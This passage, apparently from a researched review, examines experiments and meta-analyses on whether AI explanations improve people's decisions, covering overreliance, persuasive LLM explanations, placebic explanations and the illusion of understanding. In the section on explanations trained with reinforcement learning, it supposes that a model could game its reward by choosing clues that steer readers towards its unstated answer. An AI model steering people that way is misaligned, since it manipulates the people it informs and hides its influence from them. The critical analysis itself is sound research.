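If this is right, the same explanation could be useless on an easy task, where solving the problem takes no longer than checking the AI, and valuable on a hard one. This fits the factory, where the heat map let people check one spot instead of searching a whole circuit board. It also fits the LSAT questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where only 2% of participants reported using the explanations to check the AI's answers. Checking an argument about a logic problem requires doing much of the problem. Mazes are a favourable case, however, because anyone can see whether a path is blocked. Less overreliance also doesn't guarantee better decisions if people start to reject right answers too.

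### Written explanations and persuasion

Language models can now explain an answer in fluent prose, which is easier to understand than a chart of feature weights but could also make wrong answers more convincing. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 participants and two tasks. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half predicted whether a secondary school student would pass a course. For each case, they saw a table of facts and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and prompt. One group saw no explanation. The others also read one that the researchers had prompted the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Everyone made 20 decisions and learned the right answer after each.

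Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, although the researchers had predicted that it would fall as explanations became more persuasive. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and there was weaker evidence of the same effect for the mildly persuasive explanation. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed decisions down but had less influence on how often people followed the AI, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off.

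If an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow both its right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, their accuracy should rise by two points. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues looked at the two rates separately and found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would cancel some or all of this gain. A two-point gain would also be hard to detect with 80 people per condition making 20 decisions each, so the experiment can rule out a large benefit but not a small one.

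The explanations could add little in this setup because participants could see all the facts that GPT-4o had used, and most people have some idea of how education relates to income. Newer models came out before the researchers had finished collecting data. The researchers generated explanations with some of these models, compared the texts and expected similar results, but did not test the new explanations on people.

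Explanations might help people more if they included reasons the AI could be wrong. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of written explanation in a fact-checking experiment with 208 participants. Everyone saw eight claims, each with a language model's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. The researchers chose the claims so that the model was right on four and wrong on four. One group saw nothing else from the AI. Another read an explanation that justified the verdict, and a third read one that described which parts of the evidence agreed or conflicted and how this affected the model's certainty. All participants could open the two documents that the model had used.

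Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They did not have to judge whether the claims were true. An early version asked whether each claim was true or false, but people tended to read the documents and ignore the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit per claim.

| | No explanation | Explains the verdict | Explains the uncertainty |
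|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

As expected, people used the AI slightly more when the explanation justified the verdict and slightly less when it described uncertainty, but none of the differences in the first two rows is statistically significant. The three groups made the correct choice in 68.7%, 68.3% and 69.6% of cases, where a correct choice means using a right verdict or not using a wrong one. The certainty score, which people had in every condition, made a much bigger difference. They used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty.

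The last row of the table shows that people who had an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence, yet they chose about as well as those without one. They seem to have used the explanation as a summary, which might be a benefit if it saves reading but could be a risk where it leaves out something important. Because the evidence was one click away for everyone, the experiment can't show how people would treat these explanations without it. Many commercial tools only link to their sources, and Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which few people followed such links.

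### A written argument that helped

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports a much larger benefit in a small LSAT experiment. Eighty university students with a background in science or technology each answered ten hard questions with answers from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that six of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong. Twenty students saw only the AI's answers. The others also saw either the AI's probability for each option, an expert's explanation from the study by Bansal and colleagues, or the AI's own written explanation.

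| Students saw the AI's answer and ... | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| its probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| its own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The third column counts only the cases in which the AI's answer was wrong but the student chose the right one. The AI's explanation raised students' accuracy by 24 points, 16 from following more of the AI's right answers and eight from correcting more of its wrong ones. It was the only kind of support that raised students' accuracy above the AI's own 60%, though they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

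The same researchers found no such effect on visual puzzles, in which people work out which pattern of shapes completes a grid. This experiment also included a group without AI, which scored 24.6%. The groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, and their scores did not differ significantly whether they saw the AI's answer alone or with a written explanation, a heat map or probabilities. Students who read a written explanation followed 84.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones.

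In a further experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: before seeing any advice, after seeing the AI's answer and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% and then to 48.8%. The explanations raised their confidence, which the AI's answers alone had not done, but didn't improve their accuracy.

The researchers suggest that explanations in words suit verbal problems. A student can check each step of an LSAT argument against the text of the question, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture before checking it. This matches the idea that explanations help when checking is easy. But the explanations of the visual puzzles also came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the heat maps came from a different AI that made different mistakes. The group that saw only answers got a mixture from both systems, which makes it harder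 to compare that group with those who saw either kind of explanation.

The LSAT result is also hard to reconcile with the much larger experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where explanations of LSAT answers made no significant difference. Their explanations were at most two sentences long, and people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence already did better than the AI. In the 2026 study, students who saw only an answer scored 11.5 points below the AI, so they could gain a lot by following it more. Room to improve isn't enough for explanations to help, since the students who solved visual puzzles in three steps also had it and did not benefit.

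Each group had only 20 students, so a larger study would probably find a gain smaller than 24 points. The figures for corrected errors come from 80 decisions per group, of which 38 were successful in the group given the AI's explanation and 22 in the group given only its answer. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for error correction, so at least one of them may be a mistake. In the separate comparisons, accuracy was higher with the AI's explanation than with each of the other kinds of support. The result is promising but needs repeating, ideally with a group that has no AI.

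### Explanations trained on people's decisions

The explanations in these experiments came from methods that nobody had optimised for the decisions people would make with them. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to optimise explanations for such decisions. The task was to tell whether a short social media post came from a person or from GPT-5.4. The explanations listed things to look for, such as typing errors or neatly balanced phrases, but gave no verdict.

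The researchers gathered 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who read posts alongside explanations from three leading language models. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The researchers then trained a simulator to predict, from a post and its explanation, how likely people were to answer "AI". It predicted 71.0% of individual decisions correctly with both, and 60.8% when given only the post, so the wording of the explanation affected what people decided.

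Finally, they used the simulator to train another model, Qwen 3.6, to write explanations. Let q be the predicted probability that a reader will give the right answer. The main part of the reward was:

```
reward = max( 1 + log q , −5 )
```

The logarithm penalizes misleading explanations most. When q falls from 0.9 to 0.5, ln q drops by 0.59, but when q falls from 0.5 to 0.1, it drops by 1.61. Smaller penalties discouraged long explanations and large departures from the original model's style.

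In the final experiment, 693 new participants saw explanations from this model or from one of three versions of Qwen that the researchers had trained in other ways. The accuracies below are estimates adjusted for differences between participants and between posts.

| What the training rewarded | All posts | Posts by people | Posts by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions by people, as simulated | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
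| Right decisions by a language model, as simulated | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| A right verdict from the explaining model itself | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Approval by an AI judge | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

Training on people's decisions beat the next best method by more than eight points. Of these experiments, the one in the third row comes closest to showing people a model's own reasoning. That version of Qwen listed its clues before giving a verdict and was rewarded in training for correct verdicts. It reached 85.7% accuracy, but people who read its clues reached only 54.6%. Clues that accompany a correct answer may be of little use to someone else who has to find that answer.

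There is reason for caution about how the best explanations worked, because no group saw the posts without an explanation and none saw only the AI's verdict. The experiment therefore compares ways of writing explanations and can't show what an explanation adds to AI advice. If people had received only the verdicts, which were right 85.7% of the time, and followed most of them, they would probably have scored above 63.7%.

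The training also rewards any wording that moves people towards the right answer, whether or not it teaches them anything. In the first round of data, people recognised 65.3% of the AI's posts when the explanation mentioned features typical of AI writing and 37.3% when it mentioned features typical of people. A model could score well by working out the answer itself and choosing clues that hint at it, so that readers follow its unstated answer. Testing people without explanations after some practice would help to show whether they had learned to recognise AI writing.

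The groups in the final experiment were also oddly unequal, ranging from 119 to 230 people. The paper attributes this to random assignment, but equal odds would have put 173 people in each group, give or take a couple of dozen. Either the odds were unequal or some groups lost more people early on. If some groups lost more, the people who stayed may not be comparable across groups.

### What the comparison identifies

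When an experiment randomly assigns people to get AI advice with or without an explanation, the difference in accuracy between the two groups estimates the total effect of adding the explanation for that task, AI and kind of user. The estimate includes every way the explanation might affect accuracy, and calculating it doesn't require measuring what people understood.

The factory workers' gain of 7.7 points, for example, has at least two possible causes, and the results would look the same under either. The heat map may have drawn their attention to flaws they would otherwise have missed, a direct effect that would disappear if the heat map were removed. Or the workers may have learned over 200 images that dust or unusual lighting tends to mislead the AI, an indirect effect that would partly remain.

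A total effect of zero is just as ambiguous. People might gain three points of accuracy because highlighted words help them learn an AI's weaknesses, but lose three points because the highlights also make its wrong answers more persuasive. The experiment would then show no total effect even though people had learned something useful.

People in the baseline group can also learn about the AI. Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI, and 90 of those whose answers they analysed mentioned its confidence score. Of these, 27% had settled on a cut-off, typically between 80% and 100%, below which they were likely to distrust the AI. They had inferred when it fails from its scores and from feedback on their own answers. Participants were about as likely to mention using the score whether or not they had seen explanations. If both groups came to understand the AI equally well,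 comparing them would show no benefit from explanations, even if that understanding was why both groups outperformed the AI.

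## What the meta-analyses find

Some experiments find that explanations help and others find no difference, so researchers have combined them in meta-analyses. They express each study's result as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person. They then average these differences across studies, giving more weight to the more precise studies.

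### The average effect of adding an explanation

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies measured how often people chose correctly in a classification task. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine articles in much the same way.

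| | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 9 | 27 |
| AI with explanation, compared with no aid | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| AI with explanation, compared with AI-only advice | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| People in the comparison with AI-only advice | 999 | 7,706 |

The brackets show 95% intervals. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.2 is a small one. People therefore do moderately better with explained advice than with no aid, but nearly all of that benefit seems to come from the advice rather than the explanations.

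In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues used for the comparison with AI-only advice, the standard deviation of accuracy was mostly between 5 and 12 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 corresponds to between half a point and one point of accuracy. Even the upper end of Haag's interval corresponds to at most two points.

The two averages are almost the same. Haag's is statistically significant and the earlier one is not, but his interval is narrower because he had more data, so this doesn't mean that explanations improved after 2022. The two estimates are not independent, since some experiments appear in both and Haag took some missing statistics from the earlier paper. Haag counted a confidence score as part of AI-only advice, but Schemmer and colleagues counted it as a kind of explanation, so two of the 11 comparisons behind the 0.07 measure what a confidence score adds.

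An effect this small is hard to detect in a single experiment. With 100 people per group, roughly the size of the groups in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, researchers would get a significant result about one time in ten if the true effect were 0.09. They would need about 1,900 people per group to get a significant result four times in five. Most experiments of this size would therefore produce null results even if explanations helped slightly on average.

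The average also doesn't rule out large effects in particular settings, such as the circuit board factory. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74. The results Haag pooled varied less. When he removed five unusual comparisons out of 68, the share of variation that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15%, while the average stayed at about 0.10. Most of the comparisons therefore fit a small effect. Haag suspects that the few exceptions are due to differences in context, but he did not test this.

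A one-point gain in accuracy could also come from compliance alone. If the AI is right 80% of the time, people need only follow it 1.7 percentage points more often, both when it is right and when it is wrong. Haag pooled accuracy, not follow rates, so his estimate can't show whether people complied more or judged the AI's answers better. Schemmer and colleagues looked for signs of each in the nine articles they reviewed. Three gave evidence that explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice, and only one, on the fat content of meals, found that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

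### Weaker studies and different kinds of explanation

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, which is the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Typical flaws were failing to describe how people were assigned to groups and dropping participants after assignment. He rated the risk as low in 17 studies, "some concerns" in 12 and high in four. All effects below are relative to AI-only advice.

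| Studies included | Effect of adding an explanation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The effect differs significantly between the three levels of risk of bias (p = 0.02), so flawed studies probably inflate the overall average. Excluding the high-risk studies lowers the average only from 0.09 to 0.07, but it is no longer significant. Both confidence intervals contain only small effects, so whether the average is significant hardly changes the practical conclusion.

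There are some reasons to be cautious about the trend. The highest category has only four studies. For the middle category, Haag reports a p-value of 0.02 and an interval that includes zero, which can't both be right. The comparison with no aid doesn't show the same trend, since the effect was 0.62 in low-risk studies and 0.37 in those with some concerns, a difference that was not significant. Haag also departed from the standard rating procedure by rating studies as low-risk if their only problem was the lack of an analysis plan published in advance. This is reasonable in a field where few researchers publish one, but it leaves room for selective reporting even in the low-risk studies.

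Haag found no significant difference between the three kinds of explanation (p = 0.49) and concluded that the kind of explanation does not systematically affect performance. This is a little too strong, because the analysis could have missed a noticeable difference between them. The interval for counterfactuals includes both a loss and a gain of 0.2, and the interval for examples runs from a loss of 0.14 to a gain of 0.27. The analysis also has little bearing on explanations that language models write, because Haag included only these three kinds and left out the explanations that experts had prepared for Bansal and colleagues.

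Haag's preferred account is cognitive fit theory, the idea that people perform better when information comes in a form that suits the task. The theory would fit the 2026 experiments in which written explanations helped students with LSAT questions but not with visual puzzles. But Haag did not rate how well each explanation suited its task, so his results don't test the theory.

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps, which are heat maps on images. It sorts the results but doesn't pool them into one estimate. The maps sometimes improved performance, but null effects were more common and losses were not unusual. Most experiments are too small to detect a modest benefit, so counting null results can't show whether the typical effect is small or zero.

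In the review's comparison of conditions, the AI's accuracy strongly influenced the results, while features of the explanation had surprisingly little influence. This would be expected if heat maps mainly make people follow the AI more often. The preprint *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reports that heat maps led people to infer that the AI was correct and to agree with it even when its prediction was wrong or uncertain. Benefits were also less common in tasks about the image than in tasks about the AI. A heat map may therefore help people understand what the AI is doing without helping them decide what is in the image.

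### What the average leaves out

To make studies comparable, Haag excluded several kinds of experiment that matter for the hypothesis about mental models. He excluded 15 reports because participants had to predict the model's output, and another 19 because participants had no explanation while they did the task. In some of those 19, they received one only afterwards, to help with later tasks. He excluded a further 47 for unsuitable designs, including within-subject experiments, in which the same people work under more than one condition.

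These choices make sense for his purpose, because people who work first with explanations and then without them carry over what they have learned, which blurs the difference between the conditions. But the hypothesis about mental models is about that learning. Haag's rules would exclude, for example, an experiment in which fraud analysts studied explanations in the morning and worked with predictions alone in the afternoon, even though their afternoon accuracy would be good evidence of whether the explanations had taught them anything about the model.

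Part of the 0.09 effect could still come from participants learning to understand the AI better as they worked through the cases. Haag's data can't separate this indirect effect from the direct one, because he used each person's average accuracy over the whole task and did not collect measures of understanding. He also did not sort studies by how satisfied people were with the explanations. His result is the best available estimate of the total effect of showing an explanation next to AI advice, but it leaves both hypotheses largely untested.

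### Beating the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, also tested whether explanations matter, but they started by asking when people and AI perform better together. They used 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). When the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54, and when people were better alone, the combination did better than people by 0.46.

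Vaccaro and colleagues then checked whether the results differed between conditions with and without explanations. They found no significant difference and suggested that researchers might give explanations less attention.

Haag's measure and theirs are easy to confuse. Let h be the accuracy of people alone, a that of the AI alone and T their joint accuracy:

```
effect of the explanation = T(advice + explanation) − T(advice only)
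gain over the better of the two = T − max(h, a)
```

Suppose people are right 70% of the time alone, the AI is right 85% of the time, and people with the AI's advice are right 78% of the time, or 82% if the advice comes with an explanation. The explanation adds four points, but people still do three points worse than the AI alone. On the beer reviews, by contrast, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone, and adding explanations brought no further improvement.

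Within one experiment, the two measures are closely connected. In the example, the gain over the better of the person and the AI alone is −7 points without the explanation and −3 with it. The difference is the explanation's four-point effect, because max(h, a) is the same in both conditions. Subtracting the gains no longer isolates this effect when the conditions come from different experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues required each experiment to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, but not to test advice both with and without an explanation. Their analysis therefore partly compares explained advice on some tasks with unexplained advice on others, where people and the AI may have performed better or worse on their own.

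The effects in their data also varied widely, with 97.7% of the variation due to something other than sampling error. Their test could easily miss a true benefit of 0.09 amid that much variation, so its null result doesn't contradict Haag's estimate or make a strong case for abandoning research on explanations. Haag's finding that the average benefit is tiny supports their advice better than their own test does.

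In October 2026, the same researchers repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search the literature, select 420 papers and extract 1,955 effect sizes. The overall pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than whichever was better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35, although only 171 effect sizes were available for the second comparison. This time, the gain over people alone was significantly larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

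That gain includes the benefit of the advice itself. Even if the explanations did nothing, the gain would be larger if the AIs that gave them were more accurate or were tested on tasks that people find hard. Vaccaro and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory and did not correct for the number they ran. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the finished pipeline. The result is a reason to run experiments that add explanations to the advice of newer models, but it does not show that such explanations work.

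### Explanations combined with feedback

An explanation might be more useful to people who find out whether the AI was right, because they can learn which explanations tend to accompany errors. Berger, Burton and colleagues tested this idea in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (December 2025, revised May 2026), a reanalysis of the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study gave people a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right.

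Berger and colleagues separately estimated the gain over the better of the two for conditions with and without such feedback. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), 24 effect sizes | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11), 148 effect sizes |
| Without explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28), 74 effect sizes | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10), 124 effect sizes |

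Feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60 (0 to 0.94) when people had explanations, but had no clear effect when they didn't. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help people and AI together outperform either alone only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

The data are too thin to conclude that feedback matters more when people have explanations. The interval for the estimate of 0.30 includes zero, so it isn't clear that people with both explanations and feedback outperform the better of the human or the AI alone. The improvement of 0.60 is the stronger result because its interval only just reaches zero, but it mostly shows that conditions with explanations and no feedback did badly. The researchers also analysed conditions with and without explanations in separate models, and did not report a direct test of whether feedback had a larger effect with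 explanations.

The number of independent studies is smaller still. The text mentions ten studies with feedback, but the supplement lists 11 publications, and its counts of effect sizes add up to more than the 98 in the analysis. Only five of the 11 publications involved explanations, so the 24 effect sizes in the top left cell come from at most five publications. One of the five, by Bansal and colleagues, tested 11 conditions with explanations across its three tasks, so it may account for nearly half of the 24.

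Their experiments show how a comparison between studies can mislead. The researchers chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate in pilot tests. That choice made a positive result more likely, because the losses in the 2024 meta-analysis came where the AI outperformed people when each worked alone. On the reviews, people who received feedback did about equally well with and without explanations. A positive result from these experiments therefore reflects the choice of task more than the combination of explanations with feedback.

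Berger and colleagues tried to account for such differences by adding the studies' other characteristics to their analysis one at a time, and the direction of the results did not change. But with only five publications, no adjustment can separate the effect of feedback from everything else that set those experiments apart. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to get either feedback or explanations, on the same task and with the same AI, so other differences between the groups should be small and due to chance. None of the 74 papers randomised feedback in this way.

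Only three of the studies with feedback tracked how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. The others reported averages over the whole task, which would hide any improvement towards the end. Berger and colleagues obtained case-by-case data from three studies and found that people gradually moved towards the answers of a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals about it.

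## Whether satisfied users perform better

Haag's average includes explanations whether or not they satisfied users. Testing the first hypothesis, which is about satisfying explanations, requires measuring satisfaction separately from performance.

### The satisfaction scale

Hoffman and colleagues published such a measure, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, alongside their model. In the 2023 version, in *Measures for explainable AI*, users rate seven statements on a five-point scale: that they know from the explanation how the AI works, and that the explanation is satisfying, has sufficient detail, seems complete, tells them how to use the AI, is useful to their goals and shows how accurate the AI is. Only the last has much to do with when the AI might be wrong. The 2018 draft also had an item on whether the explanation lets users judge when to trust the AI and when not to. That item, which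 the 2023 version omits, is closer to what users need for catching errors.

The team first asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting whether each of nine draft items was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. It then reported a Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items of a scale, of 0.86. That is usually considered good, but the paper gives the figure right after the meeting ratings and mentions no other group that had answered the items by then. If alpha came from those ratings, it measures how consistently experts judged the items' importance, not how consistently users express satisfaction. The reported alpha also doesn't fit the average correlation of 0.71 between items printed next to it, which would give an alpha of about 0.95 with eight or nine items.

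Next, eight students and junior researchers used the scale to rate explanations of familiar technology, such as cruise control. Experts had written good explanations, and the team had written bad ones that were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. The paper reports this difference as F(1,6) = .455 with p < .08, but that F would give a p-value of about 0.5. The decimal point is probably misplaced, because if four people rated each kind of explanation, the printed means and standard deviations give an F of 4.55 and a p-value just under 0.08.

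The team concluded that the scale is valid, but the evidence shows only that people can probably tell a good explanation from a deliberately poor one. The volunteers didn't make any decisions with an AI, so their ratings can't show whether satisfied users decide better. In 2023, the team noted that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is "piecemeal or flawed".

### Preferred explanations and missed errors

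Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared what people thought of explanations with how well they used them. Participants judged from photographs whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients in each of 24 meals. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. For half of the meals, it explained its answer by showing four similar plates that it placed in the same category. For the other half, it listed the main ingredients it had recognised. The researchers called the first style inductive, because people had to work out the pattern from examples, and the second deductive, because people could reason from the facts it gave them.

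In one experiment, 183 people knew the true answer and had to predict what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people made the decision themselves. Of these, 18 worked without the AI, 19 saw only the AI's answer, and 65 saw its answer with explanations of both styles.

| | Predicting the AI: similar plates | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Deciding: similar plates | Deciding: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
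| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this style | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI made a mistake | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who made the decisions preferred and trusted the AI that listed ingredients, although they missed more of its mistakes. They followed 52% of its wrong answers, against 37% when the AI showed similar plates instead. When the AI was right, they were correct 81% of the time with ingredients and 78% with similar plates, a difference that was not significant. Overall accuracy was therefore almost the same, at roughly 73% and 74%. Their preference did little harm on this task, but it could do much more where missing an error is worse than rejecting a right answer.

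Trust and preference are also different from satisfaction, which is the feeling of understanding the AI. The closest measure in this experiment was agreement with the statement "I understand how the AI made this recommendation", which did not differ significantly between the two styles. So the experiment shows that people can feel they understand the AI about equally well with two styles of explanation and still catch more errors with one of them.

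Other results from the same experiment fit the first hypothesis. People who saw explanations felt they understood the AI better than those who saw only its answers (3.84 against 3.67 on a five-point scale), and they were more accurate (74% against 68%). But the group without explanations had only 19 people. The statistical test also treated about 2,000 answers as independent even though each person gave 24, so the p-value of 0.02 for accuracy is too low. Buçinca and colleagues did repeat both experiments with almost identical designs and report the same main results. The gain in accuracy could still come from compliance, since people who had no AI scored only 46% and would benefit from following an AI that is right three times out of four.

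### Predicting the AI and deciding with it

People who predicted the AI's decisions in one experiment preferred explanations that showed similar plates, while people who made their own decisions in the other preferred lists of ingredients. Prediction accuracy was 64% with either style, so the prediction task alone would not have revealed the difference in how many errors people caught.

Buçinca and colleagues think effort is the reason. People predicting an AI's answers have to study its explanations, but people making their own decisions can skip the explanation and accept the answer. Participants in the prediction task rated ingredient lists as more demanding. When participants didn't have to read the lists, they may have relied on the AI to avoid the work, and perhaps took the lists' difficulty as a sign of competence.

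A small follow-up study gives this account some support. Eleven people made the same decisions while saying their thoughts aloud, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the explanations that showed similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. But most were graduate students, while the online participants were crowd workers, so the difference in preference may have another cause. The two online experiments also differed in more than the task, because in the decision experiment the explanations stated the AI's answer and participants earned $5 instead of $2. Together, these studies suggest that results from a prediction task may not carry over to decisions, but they are weaker evidence that this usually happens.

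### Explanations without information

If satisfaction alone improved performance, an explanation with no information would help as long as people liked it. Psychologists call such explanations placebic. In a 1970s experiment, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the favour was small, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if given a real reason, and 93% if given the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

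In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested explanations in a nutrition app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and it recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones (such as that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm"), and ten saw real ones, which described what the app calculated and how certain it was.

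Eight of the ten people with empty explanations said they felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six who had real explanations and two who had none. Four people in each group with explanations chose the salad, and nobody without an explanation did. The groups are far too small for firm conclusions, and the choice had no clearly right answer, so it measures compliance more than performance. Eiband and colleagues recommend that future studies compare real explanations with empty ones. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether an effect comes from an explanation's content or its mere presence.

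*Beyond Satisfaction*, published in December 2025, describes a larger experiment of this kind, in which the questions did have right answers. In it, 189 Americans worked out the best age for people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. They practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. One group saw only the answers. A second also read an empty explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". A third read a useful one, such as that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Everyone then did ten new cases without explanations.

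| Explanation during practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.95 | 2.52 |

People who had read useful explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than those who had read empty ones. There was weaker evidence that they also made smaller errors than people with no explanations (p = 0.07), but they earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than that group. Yet the groups with useful and empty explanations were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

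This is good evidence that satisfaction with an AI is not enough to improve performance, but it has three limitations. The satisfaction measure included statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", so it covered more than the feeling of understanding. On a second measure, which asked whether the explanations had helped people understand, useful explanations scored slightly higher. That difference was not significant, but the data could not show that the two kinds of explanation were equal either. Finally, people took the test without the AI, so it measured what they had learned about pensions, and joint performance might have been different.

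People don't accept every poor explanation. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that users of an image classifier underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. An explanation that points to an irrelevant part of a picture looks like a mistake, but a vague sentence gives readers nothing to disagree with. Empty explanations may therefore please people mainly when they sound plausible.

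### Feeling that one understands

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and they first found it with everyday devices such as bicycles. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether explanations of an AI produce the same illusion. Participants studied a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. They saw 16 loan requests at a time in a table, where SHAP coloured each fact about a borrower red if it raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. In an online study, 107 people rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 at five points:

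| When they rated their understanding | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 |
| After predicting its output on test questions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

On average, they answered 2.66 of the eight test questions correctly, which is better than the 1.86 expected from guessing but far from showing a good grasp of the model. After seeing their results, they rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

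Writing an explanation did not significantly reduce the ratings in this study. It did in a second study, where a moderator guided 40 people through the tasks by video call and the average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95. These people spent about 11 minutes on their descriptions, while the online participants in the first study spent less than seven. Having to explain something may correct overconfidence only in people who make a serious attempt.

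The rise from 4.33 to 4.75 is harder to interpret than the later fall because everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the rise could come from spending more time with the model. The fall is a problem for the satisfaction scale because people who are asked how well they understand an AI straight after seeing an explanation are likely to overrate their understanding.

### Longer explanations and confidence

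The length of a language model's explanation can have a similar effect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people read a question and a model's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now outdated. One experiment, with 179 people, compared long explanations (roughly 60 to 115 words) with short ones (about 25 to 35 words) and with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

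People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with bare statements, and most confident in those with long explanations, but they didn't get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.50 for guessing. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

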